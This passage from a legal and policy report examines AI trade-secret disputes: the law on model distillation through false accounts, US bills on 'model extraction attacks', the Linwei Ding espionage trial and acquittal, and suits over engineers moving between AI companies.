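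A trade-secret claim requires a secret, and answers that a developer sends to anyone who asks can hardly be called secret. Supporters of the claim say the secret is what produces the answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* quotes an analysis that identifies it as "the aggregate of learned representations", which the owner offers only through controlled access. But the distiller receives only answers, so a court would have to decide whether imitating a skill amounts to acquiring the secret that produced it. Hidden chains of thought are a better candidate for trade-secret protection because the developer tries to withhold them.

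A distiller will also deny using improper means, saying that it reverse engineered a product on public sale, which the Act allows. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a customer who accepts conditions has only "possession with strings", whereas the reverse-engineering defence protects people who own the product outright. That argument has some force, but customers who promise not to build a competitor have not thereby promised secrecy, and they are generally free to publish the answers they receive. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a trade-secret claim against a software firm accused of reverse engineering a rival's program in breach of its licence, treating the breach as a matter for contract law.

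Using false identities considerably weakens the distiller's legal position, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A firm that opens thousands of accounts under invented names therefore faces more legal risk than one that pays under its own name and breaks the terms of service, even if both collect the same answers.

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million quotes in four days from a website that gave quotes to anyone. An appeals court held in 2020 that the ability to look up one quote did not make it proper to take them all, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. American developers can cite the case to argue that mass collection of public answers can be improper. The case is less useful for showing that a trade secret was taken, because the bot copied a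 large part of the database, whereas someone who distills a model copies none of its weights.

Computer-misuse law is just as unsettled. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls probably violate it. A defendant firm would cite *Van Buren* and argue that the rule it broke covered use of the answers, not entry to the system. That defence is weaker if the developer had already banned the firm, or its whole country, and the firm came back under another name.

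Chinese commentators reject the word "theft". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and called the American accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. His first point is correct about the technique and is a fair answer to anyone who treats distillation itself as theft, but it does not address the false accounts.

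### Collecting from a firm in China

A developer that won every one of these arguments would still have to prove who controlled the accounts and then enforce the judgment. The records it needs may be in China, and China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in the country without official approval. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, and the two countries have no extradition treaty, so an engineer charged in the United States can avoid trial by staying in China.

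American courts have more power over a firm that does business in the United States. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions $764.6 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers who brought files with them. A judge later reduced the award. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Defend Trade Secrets Act can reach sales abroad if an act that furthered the misappropriation took place in the United States. An AI developer could argue that queries to its American servers are such an act. But Motorola could prove that thousands of its documents had ended up at Hytera, and few victims of distillation will have such evidence.

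The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made using stolen trade secrets. But an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers only physical articles, so it could not stop a Chinese company from offering a distilled model over the internet.

The developer could also sue in China. In 2025 a Beijing court protected the structure and parameters of an AI model behind a photo effect on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, after a rival app copied them. China's revised unfair-competition law, in force since October 2025, also prohibits taking another business's data by fraud or by bypassing technical protections. As written, this seems to cover distillation through false accounts. No American developer seems to have brought such a case, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

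### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed a new definition to resolve these doubts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission, in order to build or improve another model, by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. The bill would have officials publish a list of attackers and let the President freeze their American assets.

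The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, known as the BLADE Act, has almost the same definition but would require the President to impose the sanctions. The President could waive them by certifying to Congress that a waiver serves the national interest. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that the House approach is better because a President who can withhold sanctions can use them to bargain.

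Neither definition requires a trade secret, so the hardest question in the civil cases does not arise. Both rely instead on terms of service, and *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) objects that this makes the definition too broad. Since each developer writes its own terms, it would partly decide which of its customers count as attackers. The bills name China and Russia as countries of concern, but they also cover any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. They do not cover American companies. A French start-up could therefore qualify as an attacker even if it paid for its queries under its own name.

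Both bills also let officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule, though honest customers can produce the same signs.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43–0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a US think tank on AI policy. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment with much of the same text. The BLADE Act's last recorded step was its referral to the U.S. Senate banking committee on 5 August. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

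A third proposal suggests that the law is far from a settled definition. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members put forward in October. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal exchange of ideas between open models.

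Without waiting for Congress, the White House issued a memorandum on 23 April 2026, accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promising to explore ways to hold them accountable. The memorandum is a statement of policy and does not make distillation illegal. IAPS suggested using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a sanctions law already in force. But that law applies to significant theft of trade secrets, so officials would again have to decide whether distillation is theft.

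### What governments owe one another

Almost every trading country has agreed to protect trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who took reasonable steps to protect it. Members must let owners prevent others from acquiring or using such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote defines that phrase to include breach of contract, so it covers more conduct than the American list of improper means. This might help a developer complaining of distillation, but only if the information taken was secret.

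TRIPS requires governments to provide laws and courts for private disputes, but most lawyers do not read it as a ban on a government's own spying abroad. No other treaty contains a general ban on such spying, and states practise it even though they outlaw espionage against themselves. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. For example, disabling a hospital's computers to reach a laboratory's files could be unlawful even if copying the files is not.

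The United States has long tried to separate spying for security, which it admits to, from stealing secrets to help companies, which it says it does not do. Critics doubted this distinction after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American officials said they did not share what they found with American companies.

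On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding based on that distinction. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Leaders of the G20 countries endorsed a similar commitment two months later. The US-China understanding is a political promise that no court can enforce, and the two governments have since disagreed about whether China kept it.

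Each phrase of the promise excludes some kinds of theft. An employee who carries documents home has probably not committed "cyber-enabled" theft, and a private company that hacks a rival without the government's knowledge does not break the promise. The condition about intent matters most for AI, because an army and a company can use the same model. An intelligence agency that stole weights to plan cyberattacks would stay within the wording, but one that passed them to a national AI company to help it compete would not. An outsider who learned of the break-in could rarely tell which purpose the agency had.

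### China's own rules

Chinese law treats the theft of trade secrets as a crime, with up to ten years in prison in the most serious cases. Since 2021 the criminal code has also punished anyone who steals, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for an organisation or person abroad. This offence is China's counterpart to section 1831, but it is easier to prove because the foreign recipient does not need to be connected to a government. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, goes further by covering documents and data that relate to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry foreign firms doing ordinary market research.

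Accusations against Chinese companies most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Western officials often conclude that any Chinese company must hand over what it has, or spy when told to. The Chinese government says they quote the article out of context. It points to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests, and says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws.

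Outsiders can do little to test that assurance, because Article 7 also requires people to keep secret any intelligence work they know of, and a company that wanted to refuse could not count on an independent court. The article gives developers good reason to be careful about what a Chinese partner can see, but it is poor evidence in a particular case because it applies to every company and citizen in China, and intelligence officers have never approached the great majority of them.

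## Was a government behind it? The Google engineer's case

China's intelligence law applies to everyone in the country, so prosecutors who want to tie a theft to the Chinese government need evidence about the particular thief. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury decided that they had such evidence against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, but in August the trial judge ruled that they did not. Both sides argued over the evidence in open court, so outsiders can see which part of the link to the government was not proven.

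### From notes to a start-up

Ding studied in Dalian, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in Google's supercomputing data centres. The Wire China, which covered the trial in detail, reported that he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with several Chinese companies, but one thought he had too little experience in GPU research, and another worried that he was too used to Google's in-house systems.

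In May 2022 Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded a first batch of Google documents to his personal cloud account. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Two months later Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. His summary of the law was roughly right, but he still worked at Google and was already copying the documents.

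Ding continued transferring files until the spring of 2023. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, and the trial concerned 105 of them, with 2,425 pages. They described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines built around them. They also described its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. According to Reuters, some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a trained model.

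OpenAI released ChatGPT while Ding was visiting Rongshu in Beijing, and he and Yuan changed their plans. By February 2023 they wanted to build a supercomputer for training large language models. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and sought $5 million to $8 million for it. Three well-known investment firms turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in late April and applied on his own to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in young companies. Prosecutors said that the demonstration video he submitted showed Google's technology, and that he set up a fake email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference.

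MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing while still employed by Google. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of this size. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) quotes a company document describing the plan: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

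### How Google found out

Google missed the copying for a year and a half. Its software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's way of copying removed the labels the software looked for. In early December 2023, Google noticed a new batch of uploads, and an investigator called him. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information in his possession. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was scanning his badge in California so that he would appear to be at work.

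Later that month he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Then someone outside Google told the company about the pitch, and its security staff checked his records and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Agents questioned the engineer in a car for about three hours, and he told them he had taken the notes only for his career. The jury never heard this because the agents had not read him his rights, as Judge Vince Chhabria explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025). The judge did let prosecutors use the evidence found on the engineer's devices.

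When the FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, he faced four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors raised these to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven matching counts of economic espionage.

### The facts that pointed to Beijing

The espionage counts rested mainly on what Ding did to win money and customers for Zhisuan.

| When | What Ding or his company did | Innocent or commercial explanation |
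|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cited two Chinese government policies on AI in a presentation for investors | Founders everywhere tell investors that policy is on their side |
| November 2023 | Discussed an investment of 10 million yuan with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai | He needed money, and private firms had refused |
| November 2023 | Agreed with a Chinese university's research institute to apply together for national and provincial projects | Public grants are a normal source of income for such a firm |
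| November 2023 | Named Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a ministry's think tank as prospective customers | A name on a slide may mean one meeting, or none |
| December 2023 | Applied to a Shanghai talent programme, which rewards people who bring expertise to China | He wanted the benefits it offered |
| December 2023 | Planned, in a company memo, to sell services to government agencies and universities | They buy a lot of computing power |

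The talent programme drew the most attention, because the FBI has warned for years that such programmes encourage people to steal. In his application Ding wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. This clearly states a wish to help China, but applicants to a government programme have good reason to write such sentences, whatever their own motives.

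According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors also told the jury that Ding meant to help two state-controlled organisations, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips. This is better evidence than the policy citations because it concerns specific organisations and work.

Nothing in the table involves an order, a payment for stolen documents or a report to an official. Ding approached the state bodies, which appear in the record as possible investors and customers.

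### What prosecutors had to prove

Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected this in June 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* reported. He also held that Ding need not have handed anything over, and that the benefit to the government could be strategic or reputational.

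The judge let the counts go to trial because of the company memo about selling to public bodies. He was much less persuaded by the argument that Ding knew of China's AI ambitions and meant to advance them. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state, and not just himself through an opportunity the state offered.

Under this ruling, an engineer could commit economic espionage without ever meeting an official, by stealing designs to sell a product to a state-owned company, even though the term suggests spying on a government's orders. A conviction may therefore leave open whether a government was behind the theft, even if it survives every appeal.

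At the trial in January 2026, the defence said that Ding had taken notes to remember his own work and separately started a business, and that prosecutors had never connected the two. There was no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors answered that they let him "skip huge parts of the design process", Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported. On 29 January, the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

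### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

A judge can overturn a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have found every part of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, even when the evidence is read in the prosecution's favour. Chhabria applied that test to the timing of Ding's intent. Ding had copied the documents between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, but the evidence about state bodies began in the autumn of 2023. He had to have the required intention when he committed the theft, so an intention he formed months later would not count.

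Prosecutors argued that Ding's dealings in the autumn revealed what he had planned all along. At a hearing in May, covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, the prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could draw that conclusion, but Chhabria thought the inference was "too great a leap".

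Boome's argument deserves to be taken seriously. Juries often infer intent from later conduct, since few thieves write their plans down. State bodies are also major buyers of supercomputers in China, so someone planning to build one there in early 2023 had good reason to expect to sell to them. The judge accepted a similar inference about Ding's company, Zhisuan, which Ding did not incorporate until October 2023, months after the uploads ended. On 29 June the judge upheld the theft counts, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

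But the inference about the company is stronger than the one about government customers. Ding and Yuan had a business plan by February 2023 and were showing investors a presentation for Zhisuan in April, while the copying was still going on. The evidence about government customers starts at least four months after the copying ended, so a juror would have to guess whether Ding already had those customers in mind at the time of the theft.

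The prosecutors' other argument was that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the documents to his own computer. By then he was certainly courting state bodies. The wording of the law gives this argument some support, because it lists both downloading a secret and knowingly possessing a stolen one as ways to commit economic espionage. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information twice. He also said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was the theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences". If he was right, the espionage counts failed partly because of how prosecutors presented the case.

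On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one part of the offence (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

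Ding's incompetence also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) noted in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. It is hard to believe that someone who improvised from month to month had decided a year and a half in advance to serve the Chinese state.

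The remark about making money leaves a difficult question open, because selling to a government can also benefit it. A state-owned company that receives a working supercomputer has plainly gained something. But state-owned firms, public universities and city governments are such large customers in China that almost any company selling computing infrastructure there will pursue them. If planning to sell to them were always enough to prove espionage, prosecutors could turn most thefts for a Chinese start-up in this field into espionage cases. The dates decided Ding's case, so the acquittal does not settle how much such a plan should count when it comes before the theft.

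### Whether his nationality mattered

In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Civil-rights groups had earlier accused the Justice Department of bias over its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Most of the programme's prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed.

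Prosecutors in Ding's case told the jury that it was no crime to start a business in China or to want the country to succeed. After the verdict, Ding argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and the judge rejected that claim in June 2026. The theft verdict does not depend on where Ding was born, since copying the same files for a start-up in Texas would have been the same offence. Suspicion about his nationality could have made a difference on the espionage counts, where the evidence was incomplete and the jury had to rely on its own view of his motives.

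### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave the fine as $25,000. The length of the prison sentence may affect whether Ding, who has lived in the United States for most of his adult life, can stay there. US immigration law treats a theft offence as an aggravated felony if the sentence is a year or longer, which makes deportation very hard to avoid.

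The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. It argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The lawyers cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company going.

The sentence is not unusual, though it looks short next to the ten-year maximum for each count. In 2022 a judge in the same district sentenced a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom to eight months for stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice (2022). That engineer had pleaded guilty, which normally shortens a sentence.

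Ding is appealing his conviction. The law also allows prosecutors to appeal his acquittal, because a higher court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Unless that happens, the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, which announced that he was guilty of economic espionage, is out of date. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

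### Apple's car engineers

Between 2018 and 2023, US prosecutors charged three engineers from Apple's secret self-driving car project with stealing trade secrets. All three had links to Chinese car or technology companies, but prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage.

Xiaolang Zhang told Apple in 2018 that he was moving to China and would work for XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison. XPeng said it had no indication that he had given it anything from Apple. The FBI arrested Jizhong Chen in January 2019, shortly before he was due to fly to China, and he pleaded not guilty. Weibao Wang flew to China in 2018, on the day agents searched his home. Prosecutors announced charges against him five years later, but they cannot try him while he stays there.

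The early facts of Zhang's case resemble Ding's. In both, an engineer had access to valuable files, a job in China and a plane ticket. The main difference is that Ding left behind presentations and applications addressed to state bodies. Those documents, more than anything known about the theft itself, made an espionage charge possible.

### Chip secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and both have laws that punish taking key technology abroad. Prosecutors can often win these cases without showing that a foreign government was meant to benefit, so a conviction there is little evidence of whether a government directed the theft.

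In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors brought a national-security case in which the alleged beneficiary was a company from a friendly country. They charged three people over secrets from TSMC, which manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The documents concerned its 2-nanometre process, then its newest. One of the accused had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines, and prosecutors said he wanted the information to help his new employer win orders. Tokyo Electron dismissed him and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties.

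In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker that local government helped to finance. The sentence is many times longer than Ding's. The case was against the manager, though, and local government funding for CXMT does not show that officials asked for the secrets.

An earlier Taiwanese case had a closer link to a government. Engineers left the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, for UMC, a Taiwanese company that was developing memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a firm owned by the Chinese state. In 2018 US prosecutors charged both companies with conspiring to commit economic espionage. UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser theft charge in 2020 and paid $60 million. Fujian Jinhua denied the charges and went to trial, and in 2024 a judge in San Francisco acquitted it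 despite its state ownership.

### How often prosecutors prove the link

None of these AI, car and chip cases has produced a standing verdict that a government ordered the theft. American prosecutors alleged a benefit to China in two of them, the cases against Ding and the two chip companies, but the espionage charges failed in both.

Prosecutors have done better in other industries when the link to the state existed before or during the theft. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a Californian businessman, of economic espionage over DuPont's method for making white pigment. While he was gathering the secrets, he had contracts worth more than $20 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang group, an overlap that Ding's prosecutors lacked. But on 13 July 2026, after 15 years, the Justice Department permanently dropped its charges against Pangang and three subsidiaries, according to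 Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

The small number of convictions is weak evidence that governments seldom direct such thefts. Usually the police can reach the engineer, but any official who gave instructions, and any record of those instructions, is abroad. Prosecutors can also get a prison sentence for theft without addressing whether a government directed it, as they did with Zhang.

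The clearest proof of government direction came from a case in which police caught the official himself. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation by cultivating one of its engineers. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer, who was by then cooperating with the FBI. The jury could read Xu's own messages, so it did not have to infer a government's wishes from a slide or a job application. In 2021 it convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. China called the case a fabrication. The United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

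## Theft or an ordinary change of job? Disputes between AI companies

Most engineers who leave an AI company join another that does similar work, often in the same city. These moves rarely involve a foreign government, so the disputes are about whether the engineer took confidential information to the new job and whether the new employer was involved.

California, home to most of the leading American developers, makes such moves easy. Since 1872 its law has voided nearly all non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival, and since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing clauses signed in other states. A developer there cannot stop a researcher who knows its methods from joining a competitor. It can forbid the researcher to share its secrets, but secrets and experience are hard to separate. Someone who spent a year learning that a method fails will not try it again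 in the next job, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to. An engineer who recites a former employer's exact training settings may break the law without copying a single file. Most lawsuits are about files, however, because a company can seldom prove what somebody remembered.

California rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure, which courts in some other states accept. The theory holds that a person who takes a very similar job will end up using the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden cites a 2002 ruling that the theory would turn a secrecy agreement into a ban on competing, and a 2010 ruling that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An engineer who copies files can still be liable, but a company does not acquire those files just by hiring the engineer.

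### What courts look for

A case usually begins with a bulk download shortly before a resignation. The download alone proves little, because engineers routinely copy files and some habitually back up their work to personal accounts. It is stronger evidence if the person downloaded far more than usual, if the files were unrelated to their current work, or if a rival had just offered them a job.

Deleted logs, renamed files and false statements on an exit form are better evidence of intent, since people who think they are allowed to copy something have little reason to hide it. Even these can have innocent explanations. For example, someone who wipes private messages from a work laptop before returning it may delete the logs too.

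Neither sign shows what the new employer did. To show that, the old employer needs evidence that a recruiter asked for files, that the job depended on bringing them, or that the new employer used them. Use is the hardest of these to prove from outside the company, but Beck Reed Riden describes several cases in which courts accepted indirect evidence. In 2019 WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an early court order against AllRide, a start-up founded by its former chief executive. AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, a position that WeRide's code required. In another case, a program contained the same odd bugs as a competitor's program, which is hard to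 explain without copying.

These signs are harder to interpret in a frontier model, because a sudden improvement may come from a stolen method, a published one, or more chips.

### Waymo and Uber

Waymo's suit against Uber had most of these signs. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, said Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors a car uses to map its surroundings. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy that summer for a reported $680 million in shares. In December 2016 a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

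Before Uber bought Otto, investigators working for the two companies examined Levandowski's devices and found that he still had Google files. In May 2017 Judge William Alsup found that Uber had known, or should have known, about the files when it hired him, and ordered the company to keep him away from lidar work. Uber fired him that month because he would not cooperate with its own inquiry.

Uber denied using Waymo's secrets, and searches of its computers had not found the 14,000 files. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial, so the jury never decided whether any trade secrets had reached Uber. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but said he did not believe that the company had received any trade secrets.

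Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. In March 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, for taking an internal document that tracked the project's progress. Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but let him stay free until the pandemic eased. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. The pardon cancelled the sentence but did not establish that he was innocent.

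### xAI against its engineer and OpenAI

xAI says eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, in August and OpenAI in September.

xAI's suit against OpenAI described a coordinated campaign. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded Grok's entire source code to personal accounts, that a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device, and that a finance executive had taken the company's plans for expanding data centres. xAI also said that several of those who left had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

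OpenAI replied that it had never received or used any of this. It had withdrawn Li's job offer, so he never worked there, and it said Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started. xAI had accused the recruiter of soliciting stolen code through a cloud storage link, and OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to a packet about staff benefits. OpenAI (2025) called the suit more "meritless theories" from Elon Musk, who had already sued it several times. It also asked for its legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith, though courts rarely award them.

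Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who had left xAI at around the same time. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she thought xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the thefts were significant. Before a hearing, she had tentatively described one part of xAI's theory as "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession" (Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*).

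To connect OpenAI to the taking, xAI needed facts about OpenAI's own conduct. Beck Reed Riden lists evidence that might have been enough: a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on bringing it, or traces of xAI's work in OpenAI's products or systems.

xAI had also weakened this claim by winning an early order against Li. In September 2025 Lin barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. That protected xAI's secrets, but OpenAI could not have used them through an employee who never started.

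Judge Lin arguably asked too much of xAI. The best evidence of what OpenAI did would be on OpenAI's own computers, and a company normally has to open its records only after a complaint survives a motion to dismiss. But a looser rule would let any company that loses eight employees search a competitor's files, and the threat of such a search could discourage hiring. xAI could also look for evidence through its case against Li, where Lin had allowed it to start collecting evidence from third parties in September 2025, five months before she dismissed the suit against OpenAI.

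In March 2026 Lin refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have investigated before suing. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's next complaint focused on Li, and Lin issued a final dismissal on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown inducement, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential. She said continuing would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI can still appeal.

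The ruling did not end the suit against Li. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, and he learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. No court seems to have reached a final judgment against him, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him.

### Apple and OpenAI

The largest dispute of 2026 is about consumer devices that run AI. On 10 July Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. PPC Land's *OpenAI hires 400 ex Apple staff now Apple sues over stolen secrets* (2026) names the employees as Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple in January, and Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a rare bug let one employee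 who had moved to OpenAI reach confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks after he left.

Apple also makes allegations about OpenAI's own conduct, which xAI could not do. It says OpenAI "actively coached" recruits to hide where they were going, so that Apple would not remove them at once and they could keep using its systems for another two weeks (Claims Journal's *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* (2026)). That advice could be innocent, because a recruit may simply want to finish a project or collect two weeks' pay. Apple also claims that OpenAI encouraged recruits to take files, drawings and specifications, which would have no innocent explanation if true (The Decoder's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly running a "coordinated campaign"*). In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information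 (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

OpenAI said at the outset that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", according to Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026). The company and the two former employees deny the allegations and say Apple built its case by monitoring Liu's personal messages without permission after he left. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that the case could be "very big" if OpenAI is using documents that recruits took, but not because of the hiring itself.

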